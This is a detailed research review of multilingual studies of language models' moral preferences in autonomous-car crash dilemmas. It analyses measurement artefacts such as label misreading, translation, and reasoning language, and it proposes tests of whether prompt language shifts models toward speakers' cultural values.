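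Vida and colleagues write that every model places Spanish closer to the Western languages. They suggest that much of the Spanish training text may come from Spain, which belongs to the Western cluster. But they also report that Spanish sits near the Eastern languages for Gemini and MPT 30B, so the pattern they are trying to explain is uncertain.

Together, these tests support a modest version of the third answer. The models' preferences varied with the prompt language, but the variation mostly did not follow the human clusters. The study had only four usable models, and the link between languages and cultures is rough, so a weaker cultural influence is still possible.

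### A model that saved the dog

In the scenario that opens the paper, the car can run over either a dog or a group made up of an old man, two executives, a boy and a cat. Llama 3 chose the outcome in which the group dies, an answer Vida and colleagues call representative of the model. Llama 3 70B favoured smaller groups, pets and people of low status in all three clusters.

Ahmad and Takemoto tested the same model in English and found it among the closest to people, with a distance of 0.7 to 0.8. The error of 0.67 that Vida and colleagues measured corresponds to about 2.0 on that scale. The prompt language cannot explain the gap, because the error was also large in the Western cluster, which includes English.

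GPT-3.5's result for the number of lives also reversed between Takemoto's study and this one, but the two studies may have tested different versions of the model. Takemoto used a snapshot from June 2023, while Vida and colleagues ran their tests later and specify only "GPT 3.5 Turbo".

The two answers in Takemoto's scenarios are also poorly balanced. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg generated scenarios with Takemoto's code and found that choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 scenarios about number, or 75 percent. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore get an AMCE of 0.5 for number without reading the scenario. It would also get about −0.5 for species, because the same answer saved the humans in only a quarter of the scenarios about pets.

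This flaw greatly affected the results for Llama 2 7B. When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's measured preferences reversed, because it now almost always chose "(B)". The imbalance probably matters less for GPT-3.5, because on a balanced set of scenarios it chose "Case 1" 46 percent of the time and "Case 2" 49 percent. Even so, many of the preferences Oh and Demberg measured with balanced scenarios differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

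Llama 3 70B must have responded to the content of the scenarios in both studies, because a preference for one label cannot explain either result. With Vida and colleagues' random order, such a preference would produce scores near zero, but the model's scores were strongly reversed. With Takemoto's unbalanced scenarios, a model that always chose the same case would be more than 1.5 away from people, about twice the distance that Ahmad and Takemoto found for Llama 3 70B.

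### The question or the answer format

Vida and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's change to the system prompt, and in particular to the word "better" in Takemoto's question. They did not test this explanation, which could also apply to Llama 3 70B.

Oh and Demberg ran the closest available test on Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the model. When they changed "better for autonomous driving" to "better for you", 14 percent of its answers changed. But adding only a pair of vertical bars between the parts of the prompt changed 11 percent, and some of these changes were random because the model sampled its answers. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20 percent of the answers, and listing "Case 2" before "Case 1" changed 37 percent, so the answer format mattered more than this change of wording. Both wordings contained "better", so the test doesn't show what happens without that word.

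The other possible explanation is that the model misread the answer labels. When told to "choose one of the two scenarios", it may have typed the number of the group it chose to save. This is an inference, not a finding of any of these studies. In the opening example, a model that typed "2" to save the four people and the cat would appear to have killed them to save a dog.

The next table shows how well a consistent misreading, which would reverse every preference between groups, fits Llama 3 70B.

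| Factor | People favour | Llama 3 70B favoured | With the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Larger groups | Smaller groups | Agrees with people |
| Species | Humans | Pets | Agrees |
| Status | Higher status | Lower status | Agrees |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Pedestrians, slightly | Passengers | Agrees |
| Gender | Females, slightly | Males, slightly | Agrees |
| Age | The young | Neither, or slightly the elderly in Spanish | Agrees in Spanish only |
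| Law | Lawful pedestrians | Lawful pedestrians, slightly, in some clusters | Disagrees |
| Fitness | Fit characters | Neither | No preference |
| Swerving or staying on course | Staying on course, very slightly | Neither | No preference |

The main evidence against a consistent misreading of the labels is that the models favoured lawful pedestrians. This evidence is weak for Llama 3 70B, which favoured them only slightly, and better for GPT-3.5, which favoured them strongly. Gemini favoured both lawful pedestrians and humans, so it probably read the labels correctly. Misreading is therefore a plausible explanation for Llama 3 70B but a poor one for the other large models.

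### Reversing the signs

Vida and colleagues published their code and raw results, so a researcher can reverse the sign of every Llama 3 70B score and recompute the error exactly. Their summary figures already set limits on the result. Let *M*² be the average of the model's squared scores, *H*² the same average for people, and *R* the published error. Reversing the model's signs changes only the term that multiplies the two sets of scores, so the new error is

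√(2(*M*² + *H*²) − *R*²).

The errors of the three models without preferences imply that *H* is about 0.33, so *H*² is about 0.11, and *R*² is 0.67², or 0.45. The summary does not give *M*², but it cannot exceed the average size of the model's scores, 0.26, because squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its size. The new error is therefore at most √(2(0.26 + 0.11) − 0.45), or about 0.54. The error also cannot be much below 0.2, because the model was almost indifferent to age and law, which matter to people.

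Reversing the signs would certainly bring Llama 3 70B closer to people, but its error could then be anywhere from 0.2, the best of the seven models, to 0.54, still the worst. Ahmad and Takemoto's distances for the same model correspond to errors of 0.23 to 0.27, which are within this range.

Reversing the signs would also help a model that really did prefer dogs to people, so a large improvement would not prove that the model misread the labels. A better test is to compare the reversed scores with those the same model produced under Takemoto's prompt, which Ahmad and Takemoto published in full. If the two sets rise and fall together across the nine factors, misreading is the more likely explanation. If they differ on several, the prompt probably changed the model's choices in some other way.

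### A pilot with obvious cases

The most direct way to test whether the model understands the task is to give it a few easy scenarios in exactly the same format before the main study. One person against one dog is a good start, but some people save the dog, so the pilot should also include scenarios in which one outcome kills a person and the other kills nobody. No ordinary moral view favours the death, so a model that chooses it has almost certainly misunderstood the task.

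Oh and Demberg ran a similar check with Takemoto's wording. The car killed a group in one outcome and spared the same group in the other. Llama 3.1 70B spared the group in 99 percent of cases when the outcomes were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and in 94 percent when they were labeled "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 7B fell from about 90 percent to 51 percent, which is no better than guessing. Because a model can pass with one set of labels and fail with another, these results do not show that Llama 3 70B understood Vida and colleagues' format.

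Each outcome should appear first in half of the pilot scenarios. The pattern of answers then points to the problem:

| Answers in the pilot | Likely problem | Effect on the main study |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always spares the person | None | Signs are probably correct |
| Nearly always kills the person, even when the alternative kills nobody | Names the group it wants to save | Preferences between groups have the wrong sign |
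| Always gives the same number | Prefers a label or position | Scores shrink to zero |
| Correct in some languages only | Misreads some translations | False differences between languages |

The researcher can also ask the model, in a separate chat, who dies if it answers "1". A wrong reply confirms that the format is the problem, and the researcher can rewrite the instruction to ask which group the car should save.

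The pilot has to cover every prompt language, because differences in how often a model misreads the scenarios could look like cultural differences. If a model misreads a share *q* of the scenarios at random, an AMCE of *a* becomes (1 − 2*q*) × *a*. Suppose its AMCE for saving the larger group would be 0.8 in every language if it always understood the task. If it misreads 90 percent of the Spanish scenarios and 75 percent of the Japanese ones, the measured AMCE will be −0.64 in Spanish and −0.40 in Japanese. That would look like a difference between Southern and Eastern values and fit Llama 3 70B's weaker preferences in the Eastern languages. Running twenty easy scenarios in each of the ten languages, in both orders, would take only 400 queries per model.

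## Comparing 107 languages with 130 countries

MultiTP extends the comparison from ten languages to 107. In the first version, *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more in English, Korean, Hungarian and Chinese than in Hindi and Somali, and called such differences "language inequality". The final version (2025) covers 19 models and finds no tendency for them to do worse in languages with fewer speakers. Neither version tests whether prompting a model in a language moves its answers closer to those of people who speak that language, but the released data could be used to test this.

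### Nineteen models

The final dataset has 460 scenarios in 107 language versions, each with the two groups in both orders, which makes 98,440 prompts per model. There are slightly fewer than 107 distinct languages because the translation software lists Chinese in two scripts and Hebrew under two codes. None of the 19 models tested is a Claude model; Jin and colleagues found early on that Claude refused to answer questions about whose life to save.

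The researchers averaged each model's misalignment scores (MIS) over languages, giving more weight to languages with more speakers. They also measured language sensitivity, which is how much a model's preferences vary with the prompt language. The table lists 12 of the models.

| Model | MIS | Language sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 14.9 |
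| GPT-3 | 0.64 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 19.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.77 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 15.8 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 1.08 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.08 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.10 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.20 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.45 | 18.1 |

Only the first three models score below 0.6, and all are from the Llama 3 and 3.1 generations. In several other families, the larger models did worse. Qwen 2 scored 0.77 with 7 billion parameters and 1.20 with 72 billion, and Gemma 2's score rose from 0.96 to 1.08 to 1.17 with model size. Takemoto's English tests found the opposite trend. Temperature may explain part of the difference. Takemoto let the models sample their answers, while MultiTP used temperature zero, which turns a confident model's preferences into all-or-nothing answers.

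Jin and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o Mini's last place to all-or-nothing answers, but these cannot be the whole reason. A model that always sides with the majority scores only 0.79, and 13 of the 19 models did worse than that. To reach 1.45 in a language where it always saved humans over pets, GPT-4o Mini would have to oppose the majority completely or almost completely on at least four of the other five factors.

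Refusals may have inflated the scores. If the analysis enters a rate of zero when a model gave no usable answer on a factor, it treats a refusal as a complete preference for the minority's side. This would also fit the finding that the total score followed the scores for gender, age and fitness most closely, because the models avoided the topic of gender. This is a guess, but Jin and colleagues have published their analysis notebook and results, so anyone can check it.

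Variation between languages also raises the scores. The appendix gives average sparing rates for the Llama models, and those of Llama 3.1 8B are only about 0.23 away from the world average. Its MIS is 0.75 because Jin and colleagues compute the distance in each language and then average the distances. Llama 3.1 70B has a better MIS, but its average rates are farther from the world average, at 0.33, mainly because it saves women in 85 percent of cases, while people do so in about 55 percent.

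### From languages to countries

To match prompt languages with the countries in the human data, Jin and colleagues used Wikipedia's language pages to list the main languages of more than 170 countries and territories, with the number of people who speak each as a first language. They offer this list, with a tentative formula, to researchers who want a score for each country, but did not use it in their main analysis.

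Canada is a good example because it has two main languages. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the model's MIS in English and in French. Suppose they are 0.60 and 0.80.
2. Find each language's share of the country's speakers. In the tables of Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, 77 percent of Canadian survey interviews were in English and 23 percent in French, which will do as a stand-in.
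3. Take the weighted average: 0.77 × 0.60 + 0.23 × 0.80 ≈ 0.65.

The first version's appendix instead describes averaging the model's answers across a country's languages before comparing them with the answers of the country's people. Vicario and colleagues use the same order for their own survey data. Averaging first lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. The final version's formula keeps those errors, which is closer to what a Canadian user would experience, because they would see the model's answers in English or French rather than an average of the two.

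Neither method can distinguish countries that share a language. Google Translate produces one kind of English and one kind of Spanish, so a model receives the same prompts for the United States as for the United Kingdom, and the same for Spain as for Mexico. The list gives English as the only language of 19 places and Spanish as the only language of 18. The formula in the final version gives all places in such a group the same score. The older method can give them different scores, but only because their people answered differently.

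Dao-Sy and colleagues compared models with each country's own human scores, and their results show how small those differences can be. For an unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, the MIS was 0.873 in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and between 1.015 and 1.041 in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Most of this gap comes from the model giving different answers in English and in Spanish, although on a map it would look like a cultural divide between English-speaking and Latin American countries.

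The list also has gaps that a new study should repair:

- It gives English as the only language of Uganda and French as the only language of Burkina Faso, although most people there grow up speaking something else.
- It assigns Ethiopia only Oromo and the Maldives only Dhivehi, and MultiTP contains neither. It does contain Amharic, the language of 85 percent of the Ethiopian interviews in the tables of Vicario and colleagues.
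- It leaves Guernsey and the Isle of Man without any language.
- Thirty of the 107 language versions, among them Telugu, Javanese, Latin and Esperanto, belong to no country on the list.

### Four clusters of languages

The sensitivity scores run from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. Their size suggests that they are spreads in percentage points. If so, even the steadiest model varied more than chance would explain, since random answers to about 77 scenarios per factor would make a sparing rate vary by roughly 6 points between languages. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have a higher MIS (a correlation of 0.43, p = 0.07), partly because variation automatically raises the average distance.

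Jin and colleagues then grouped the languages by the preferences a model showed in them. For Llama 3.1 70B they found four clusters, which match no obvious cultural or linguistic grouping:

| Cluster | Some of its languages |
|---|---|
| A | Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Somali, Xhosa, Tamil, Punjabi, Maori, Dutch |
| B | Spanish, German, Russian, Italian, Bosnian, Croatian, Slovak, Bengali, Persian, Swahili |
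| C | English, French, Portuguese, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Serbian, Czech, Catalan |
| D | Hungarian, Luxembourgish, Thai, Kazakh, Uzbek, Burmese, Zulu, Yiddish |

The clusters separate Spanish from Portuguese and Catalan, Czech from Slovak, and Zulu from Xhosa. They also separate Serbian from Bosnian and Croatian, although speakers of the three understand one another easily. GPT-4 separated Serbian from the other two as well, so something in the text itself, such as the alphabet, may cause the split. GPT-4 grouped Spanish with Latin, Tajik and Cebuano.

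Some of the boundaries between clusters are probably accidental. Hebrew appears under two codes, and the text should be nearly the same under both. The two versions fall in the same cluster for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4, but in different clusters for GPT-3. The duplicate was presumably an oversight, but it is a useful check that takes almost no extra work, and a new study could include two copies of several languages on purpose. If copies of the same language often fall in different clusters, the clusters are too unstable to interpret.

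Llama's clusters show a faint pattern. The most widely spoken languages are all in B and C, while A and D consist largely of languages with little text on the internet, though Dutch and Hungarian are exceptions. The model may therefore answer differently in languages it has learned less well, regardless of the speakers' culture.

### Large and small languages

Jin and colleagues tested for inequality by correlating each model's MIS in a language with that language's number of speakers. If models did worse in languages with fewer speakers, the correlation would be negative. It was close to zero for every model, ranging from −0.07 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.09 for Llama 2 70B and Qwen 2 72B. Eight of the 19 correlations were negative, nine were positive and two were zero.

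The abstract nevertheless reports "significant variance" in alignment across languages. The two findings are compatible because the scores differ a great deal between languages, but not in line with the number of speakers. The first version's examples also fit this pattern, since GPT-4 did well in Hungarian, which has around 13 million speakers, and badly in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions.

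Still, the near-zero correlation with number of speakers is weak evidence that models treat small languages equally well. The number of speakers is a poor measure of how much text a model has learned from. Punjabi has many times more speakers than Danish, but probably far less text in the training data. The few languages with the most speakers also dominate a correlation with raw speaker numbers, so the other hundred hardly affect it. A rank correlation with the amount of training text, or with the number of Wikipedia articles as a substitute, would be a better test.

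A smaller issue is that the published p-values appear inconsistent with a sample of 107 languages. The two largest correlations have p-values of 0.25, which would require about 145 data points or more. With 107 languages, a correlation of 0.09 would give a p-value above 0.3. The table may count some languages more than once, for instance once per country, so it would be worth recomputing from the released results before relying on it.

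The choice of MIS matters more than any of this. A model that understood nothing in Lao and picked groups at random would score about 0.52 there, slightly better than the best model's overall result. Poor understanding can therefore lower, and so improve, the score in a small language. We might see a correlation near zero if some models fail in such languages by guessing and others by giving extreme answers.

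Direct tests of understanding do show inequality between languages. For the first version, Jin and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's explanations in each language. In most languages all of them made sense, but many did not in Zulu and Maori, and some also failed in Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian. In one Zulu answer, the model repeated a meaningless sentence about testing a male doctor "as a rule". Swapping the order of the two groups left GPT-4's choices unchanged in most languages but not in Amharic or Mongolian. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models are likely to do better, but the method is sound. Reporting the order test and a comprehension test for each language shows more about inequality than a correlation with MIS does.

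### A low score is not a shift towards the speakers

The first version shows how three GPT models answered one dilemma, whether to save a boy or an elderly man, in three languages. GPT-3 chose the boy in Swahili. In German it chose the elderly man, even though the reason it gave was that the boy had more time left to contribute to society. It also chose the elderly man in Chinese, on the grounds that old people have more experience and that their families depend on them. This sounds like the respect for elders that Awad and colleagues associate with Eastern countries, so a reader who saw only the Chinese answer could easily attribute it to culture.

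Averaging over hundreds of scenarios removes such accidents, but a model can still match a country for reasons unrelated to the prompt language. Japanese people save the larger group in 69 percent of cases, which is unusually low. A model that saved the larger group at that rate in every language would match Japan perfectly on this factor when prompted in Japanese, but it would match Japan just as well when prompted in Finnish.

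The reverse can also happen. Suppose Americans save the larger group in 80 percent of cases, while a model saves it in 95 percent of cases in English and 90 percent in Japanese. The table gives the size of the model's error in percentage points for each combination, with its square in brackets.

| Prompt language | Compared with Americans | Compared with Japanese people |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15 (225) | 26 (676) |
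| Japanese | 10 (100) | 21 (441) |

The model's answers in Japanese are closer to Americans' answers than to Japanese people's, and they differ more from Japanese people's answers than its English answers differ from Americans'. The model fails by both standards. But switching from English to Japanese moved its answers 5 points in the right direction, compared with an 11-point difference between Americans and Japanese people.

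To detect such a shift, a researcher has to compare each language with both its own country and the others. The squared errors add up to 225 + 441 = 666 for the matching pairs and 676 + 100 = 776 for the crossed pairs. The matching pairs have the smaller total, so the model adapted. The errors have to be squared because both totals would otherwise be 36.

The method works because most of the distance cancels. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the model's preference vectors in two languages, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ those of the people in the matching countries. The matching total minus the crossed total is

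−2(*m*₁ − *m*₂) · (*h*₁ − *h*₂).

The dot multiplies the two differences factor by factor and adds up the results. The total is negative when the model differs between the languages in the same direction as the people do, positive when it differs in the opposite direction, and zero when it does not differ. In the example, the total is −2 × 5 × 11 = −110. Being too extreme in every language does not in itself affect the total, and neither does being close to a coin flip.

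### What the published results already suggest

MultiTP's appendices do not contain the preference vectors for each language, so the full test needs the data files. The lists of clusters allow a rough version. If models followed cultural differences, two languages from the same human cluster should share a model's cluster more often than two languages from different ones. The next table applies this to the ten languages that Vida and colleagues assigned to the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. (Japanese is missing from the list for Llama 3.1 70B.)

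| Model | Pairs from the same human cluster that the model groups together | Pairs from different human clusters that the model groups together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 of 13 | 11 of 23 |
| GPT-4 | 5 of 16 | 7 of 29 |
| GPT-3 | 5 of 16 | 13 of 29 |
| Total | 17 of 45 (38%) | 31 of 81 (38%) |

There is no difference. Ten languages are too few to rule out a weak effect, and assigning French to the Western cluster was almost arbitrary, but a strong cultural pattern should have been visible here.

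Dao-Sy and colleagues tested newer models and say they prompted them in each country's own language. They compare the answers only with that country's human scores, but they could compare all 20 model vectors with all 20 human ones without new queries. Before that comparison, the language of the prompts needs checking. Romania, Serbia, Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan share no main language, yet Llama-3.3-70B scored between 0.849 and 0.864 in all four, close to its 0.873 in the United States. In Japan and Brazil it scored 0.521. Either the model answers almost alike in several unrelated languages, or some of the prompts were in English.

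Outside the Moral Machine, Vicario and colleagues come closest to the full test. They gave GPT-4o mini 13 questions from two international surveys, such as whether divorce or cheating on taxes can ever be justified, in the languages of the original interviews. They asked each question ten times per language and combined the answers for each country, weighting each language by its share of the interviews. They then compared the distances between countries in the model's answers with the distances between the actual populations.

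The model's answers varied with the language but did not preserve the differences between countries. The gap between Western, rich and democratic countries and the rest of the world shrank, mainly because its answers on matters such as homosexuality, abortion and divorce stayed near the Western range in every language. On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's own answers do. Similarly, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found only sparse and inconsistent links between a model's decisions in six languages and the moral values of native speakers.

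Both studies use questions other than those in the Moral Machine, and Vicario and colleagues tested a single model from 2024. The two studies make it less likely that prompting a model in a language shifts its answers toward the culture of that language's speakers, but they cannot replace the test on the Moral Machine dilemmas.

### Running the test on the released data

Jin and colleagues have published their results in a compressed folder alongside their code, and the Moral Machine team has publicly released its human data by country. The human scores for the test should come from that dataset, not from the experiment's results site, which Ng and Kasneci used. The site rescales its scores, so a factor on which countries barely differ would count as much as one on which they differ widely.

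Countries that share a language are not independent evidence, because the model's answers for them are identical. If they were counted separately, the 18 Spanish-speaking places would count as 18 successes or 18 failures. Averaging their human scores into one vector is better. This leaves at most 77 languages to compare, and fewer once places without enough respondents are excluded. The researcher then computes the squared distance between the model's vector for each language and every human vector, and compares the distances for matching pairs with the rest.

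To test whether the result is due to chance, the researcher can randomly reassign the human vectors to the languages a few thousand times, recalculating the total for the matching pairs each time. If the true assignment gives a lower total than 95 percent of the random ones, the model's answers follow the speakers' preferences to some extent. Repeating the test with vectors swapped only within regions would show whether the model distinguishes Japan from China, or only East Asia from Europe.

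A positive result could arise without cultural knowledge. Models may have weaker preferences in languages they understand poorly, and people in some of the countries where those languages are spoken may also have weaker preferences, particularly for saving more lives and for saving the young. The Southern cluster offers a way to distinguish the two explanations, because people there have a weaker preference than others for sparing humans over pets but stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. Poor comprehension would weaken all three preferences in a model, while cultural knowledge would weaken the first and strengthen the other two.

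The Moral Machine site offered only ten languages, so speakers of most of MultiTP's languages judged the dilemmas from the drawings or in a second language. For Icelandic or Amharic, the test can compare a model with the people of a country, but no calculation can show how those people would have answered in their own language.

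## Finding out why the language changes the verdict

Language models' preferences in the Moral Machine dilemmas vary with the prompt language, but this variation mostly doesn't track the preferences of the people who speak each language. At least five causes could produce it, and testing each language in only one way can't distinguish them. The research that comes closest to separating them uses dilemmas about family quarrels, everyday duties and bribes, so its results only partly apply to crash dilemmas.

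### Five explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model learned cultural values from text in the language | Verdicts shift towards those of the language's speakers |
| The model understands the language less well | Preferences weaken, and the model gets simple questions about who dies wrong |
| The translation altered the dilemma | A better translation removes the difference |
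| Safety training is uneven across languages | Refusals vary by language, and verdicts differ most on sensitive factors such as gender |
| The model reasons in a different language | Verdicts follow the language of the reasoning, whatever the language of the dilemma |

The cultural explanation assumes that what a model learned from Japanese text stays somewhat separate from what it learned from English text. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It found that models make most decisions about meaning in an internal representation close to English, although this tendency is stronger in some models than in others.

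Translation probably preserves the general moral sense of a text. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had a language model translate about 50,000 social media posts into Polish. Software trained to detect moral themes did almost as well on the Polish posts as on the English ones, and the main losses were in slang, vulgarity and culturally loaded expressions. Crash dilemmas contain little such language, so the bigger risk there is mistranslating the word for a character.

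Automatic checks may miss such an error. Jin and colleagues translated their prompts back into English and compared the results with the originals using cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. One wrong noun would barely lower that score. A low score doesn't prove a translation is bad either, since "frenemy" and its natural Chinese counterpart, "plastic sister", score only 0.43.

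There is direct evidence that safety training transfers poorly between languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained models to refuse harmful requests and tested them in 12 European languages. Training in English alone did not make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Neither study tested choices between lives, but both make it plausible that a model would refuse to choose between a man and a woman in English but answer in another language.

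### Separating the dilemma from the reasoning

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma about wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. It may have interpreted the story differently in Chinese or applied different standards when reasoning in Chinese.

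To find out whether the language of the dilemma or the language of the reasoning changes the verdict, the team varied the two separately. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. They asked each model to judge every dilemma in English and in Chinese, reasoning once in each language for each version. Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and two others produced no separate reasoning.

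The table shows how often Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, decided that the author of a Reddit post had acted wrongly:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 46.3% | 29.9% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 46.5% | 38.5% |

An ordinary test changes both languages at once, comparing only the top left cell with the bottom right one. It would show a drop of 7.8 points but not which change caused it. Changing only the reasoning language moved the rate by 16.4 points for English dilemmas and 8.0 for Chinese ones, an average of 12.2. Changing only the language of the dilemma moved it by 0.2 points when the model reasoned in English and 8.6 when it reasoned in Chinese, an average of 4.4.

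Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the Reddit verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the dilemma's language shifted them by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese collection were almost the same (6.9 and 3.3). Li and colleagues describe the reasoning language as having about twice the variance, although these figures are average shifts. The exact ratio is uncertain because the verdict rates in their appendix imply about 1.6 for the Reddit dilemmas and 3.0 for the Chinese ones.

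A few models also account for much of the difference between the effects of the reasoning language and the dilemma's language. When the team repeated the Reddit test with Google Translate, the reasoning language again had more than twice the effect of the dilemma's language on average. But in five of the eight models, the two effects were about equal or the dilemma's language had the larger effect.

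### Language or persona

Part of the effect probably comes from the instruction. Li and colleagues told the models to be "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or the English equivalent, which assigns a persona as well as a language.

Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, never obeyed the instruction to reason in English when it was given dilemmas from the Chinese collection in Chinese. The instruction still raised its share of "acted wrongly" verdicts from 31.5 to 43.6 percent, an increase that the reasoning language cannot explain. Among the six models that obeyed this instruction more than 90 percent of the time, the reasoning language had only 1.46 times the effect of the dilemma's language.

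The team tried to remove the persona by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12 to 33 percent, but the test used only 30 stories, and the reductions for Claude and Qwen appear to be one story each.

Other studies also suggest that telling a model which language to reason in may not fully control how it reasons. According to *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), models asked to reason in a user's language often drift into English or another language, and forcing them to use the requested language makes their answers less accurate. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut off models' written reasoning partway through mathematics problems in 11 languages. The models could sometimes already give the right answer, and their internal progress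 towards it followed a similar path in every language. The written reasoning is therefore only part of how a model reaches an answer.

Weaker understanding may also contribute to the apparent effect of the reasoning language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gave models reasoning written in Swahili or Telugu, and then the same reasoning translated into English. The models usually answered more accurately with the English version.

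### What an ordinary test misses

The average shifts understate how many individual verdicts changed, because harsher and more lenient changes cancel out. The appendix of Li and colleagues also gives the share of verdicts that changed. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing either language reversed about 18 percent of verdicts. On the Chinese collection, changing the dilemma's language reversed about 16 percent, and changing the reasoning language reversed about 13 percent. The dilemma's language therefore affects at least as many verdicts as the reasoning language. The reasoning language has the larger average effect because most of the verdicts it changes are more lenient when the model reasons in Chinese.

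Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with language. Li and colleagues ran each prompt once at temperature zero, so they could not measure how often a trivial change would reverse a verdict. In Oh and Demberg's tests with crash dilemmas, even adding punctuation changed some answers.

Li and colleagues also report that four of the nine models changed their pattern between the two collections. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing either language reversed a similar number of verdicts, while on the Chinese collection, changing the dilemma's language reversed clearly more. A test with one collection, or with only matching languages, would have missed this. But the number of models that changed depends on the cutoff. The team treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as balanced, and three of the four models had ratios between 0.82 and 0.84 on the Reddit dilemmas. With a lower limit of 0.85, only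 Claude and Magistral would have changed.

### What carries over to crash dilemmas

None of these dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, and Li and colleagues say that life-and-death decisions need their own tests. Their main finding may not carry over to crash dilemmas. The models mostly changed how harshly they judged, while the order of their moral priorities stayed similar (an average rank correlation of 0.88). A crash dilemma has no lenient verdict, because one group dies whatever the model chooses, so a general shift towards leniency need not change any AMCE.

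The language of written reasoning also cannot explain most of the existing Moral Machine results. In MultiTP and the ten-language study by Vida and colleagues, the models answered without first reasoning in writing, but their preferences still varied with the language of the prompt. The language of reasoning could matter more for newer models that reason before they answer.

People's answers can depend on language too. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) reviews experiments in which bilingual people made more utilitarian choices in a foreign language, possibly because a foreign language stirs less emotion. Some Moral Machine visitors probably used the site in a second language, which may have slightly raised their scores for saving more lives.

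### An English advantage against native judgments

The best evidence on weaker understanding comes from *One Model, Many Morals*, in which Sualeha Farid and colleagues asked 13 open models whether everyday actions are acceptable, using Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their four datasets, UniMoral, contains dilemmas and judgments collected separately from speakers of each language. A model that had learned each community's values should do about equally well in all six.

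The models did not. Their average scores on UniMoral, where 1 means full agreement with the majority of native speakers, were:

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Nobody had translated the dilemmas, so translation cannot explain these differences. Weaker understanding may contribute, but the Hindi score looks too low for that alone. If each dilemma offers two equally common answers, guessing would score about 0.50 and always giving the same answer would score about 0.33. The models may have had trouble with the answer format in Hindi, or favoured one option regardless of content. Hindi speakers may also have disagreed more among themselves, which would make the majority view harder to predict.

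On a Chinese dataset translated into the other languages, the models did best in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Prompting in Chinese did not give the models an advantage in matching Chinese people's judgments, which counts against the cultural explanation.

In one model, the reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues analysed the explanations of Qwen 3.5 27B, the model with the best average score, and found that utilitarian reasons were the most common in every language except Hindi, where the most common reasons were about duty. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the reasons, and an expert who checked 40 explanations in English and Hindi mostly agreed with its classifications.

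The team also searched the public training data of OLMo 2 32B for passages that matched the model's answers word for word. Only about 3 percent of the words in its English answers appeared in such matches, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. The overlap was also nearly the same for correct and incorrect verdicts, so the model was probably not copying moral judgments from particular texts.

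The search is less informative about whether models absorb cultural values, because a model could learn respect for elders from thousands of Chinese stories without repeating a sentence from any of them. Most matching documents were in the language of the answer, but for Arabic and Hindi, most of the ten most frequently matched web pages were in English. OLMo 2 is also primarily an English model, so a model trained on more Arabic or Hindi might behave differently.

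These are also not Moral Machine dilemmas, and the scores measure agreement with a majority verdict, not the strength of a preference. The gap in understanding probably carries over to Moral Machine dilemmas to some extent, because a model that misjudges a simple Hindi story may also misread a Hindi crash scenario. The gap may be smaller with MultiTP's prompts, which are short and simple.

### When the prompt leaves the institutions vague

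*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested a specific version of the cultural explanation. People who live with corrupt officials may write about bribes more tolerantly, and a model may pick up that attitude from their language. The study asked six models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, to rate the acceptability of various actions from 1 to 5.

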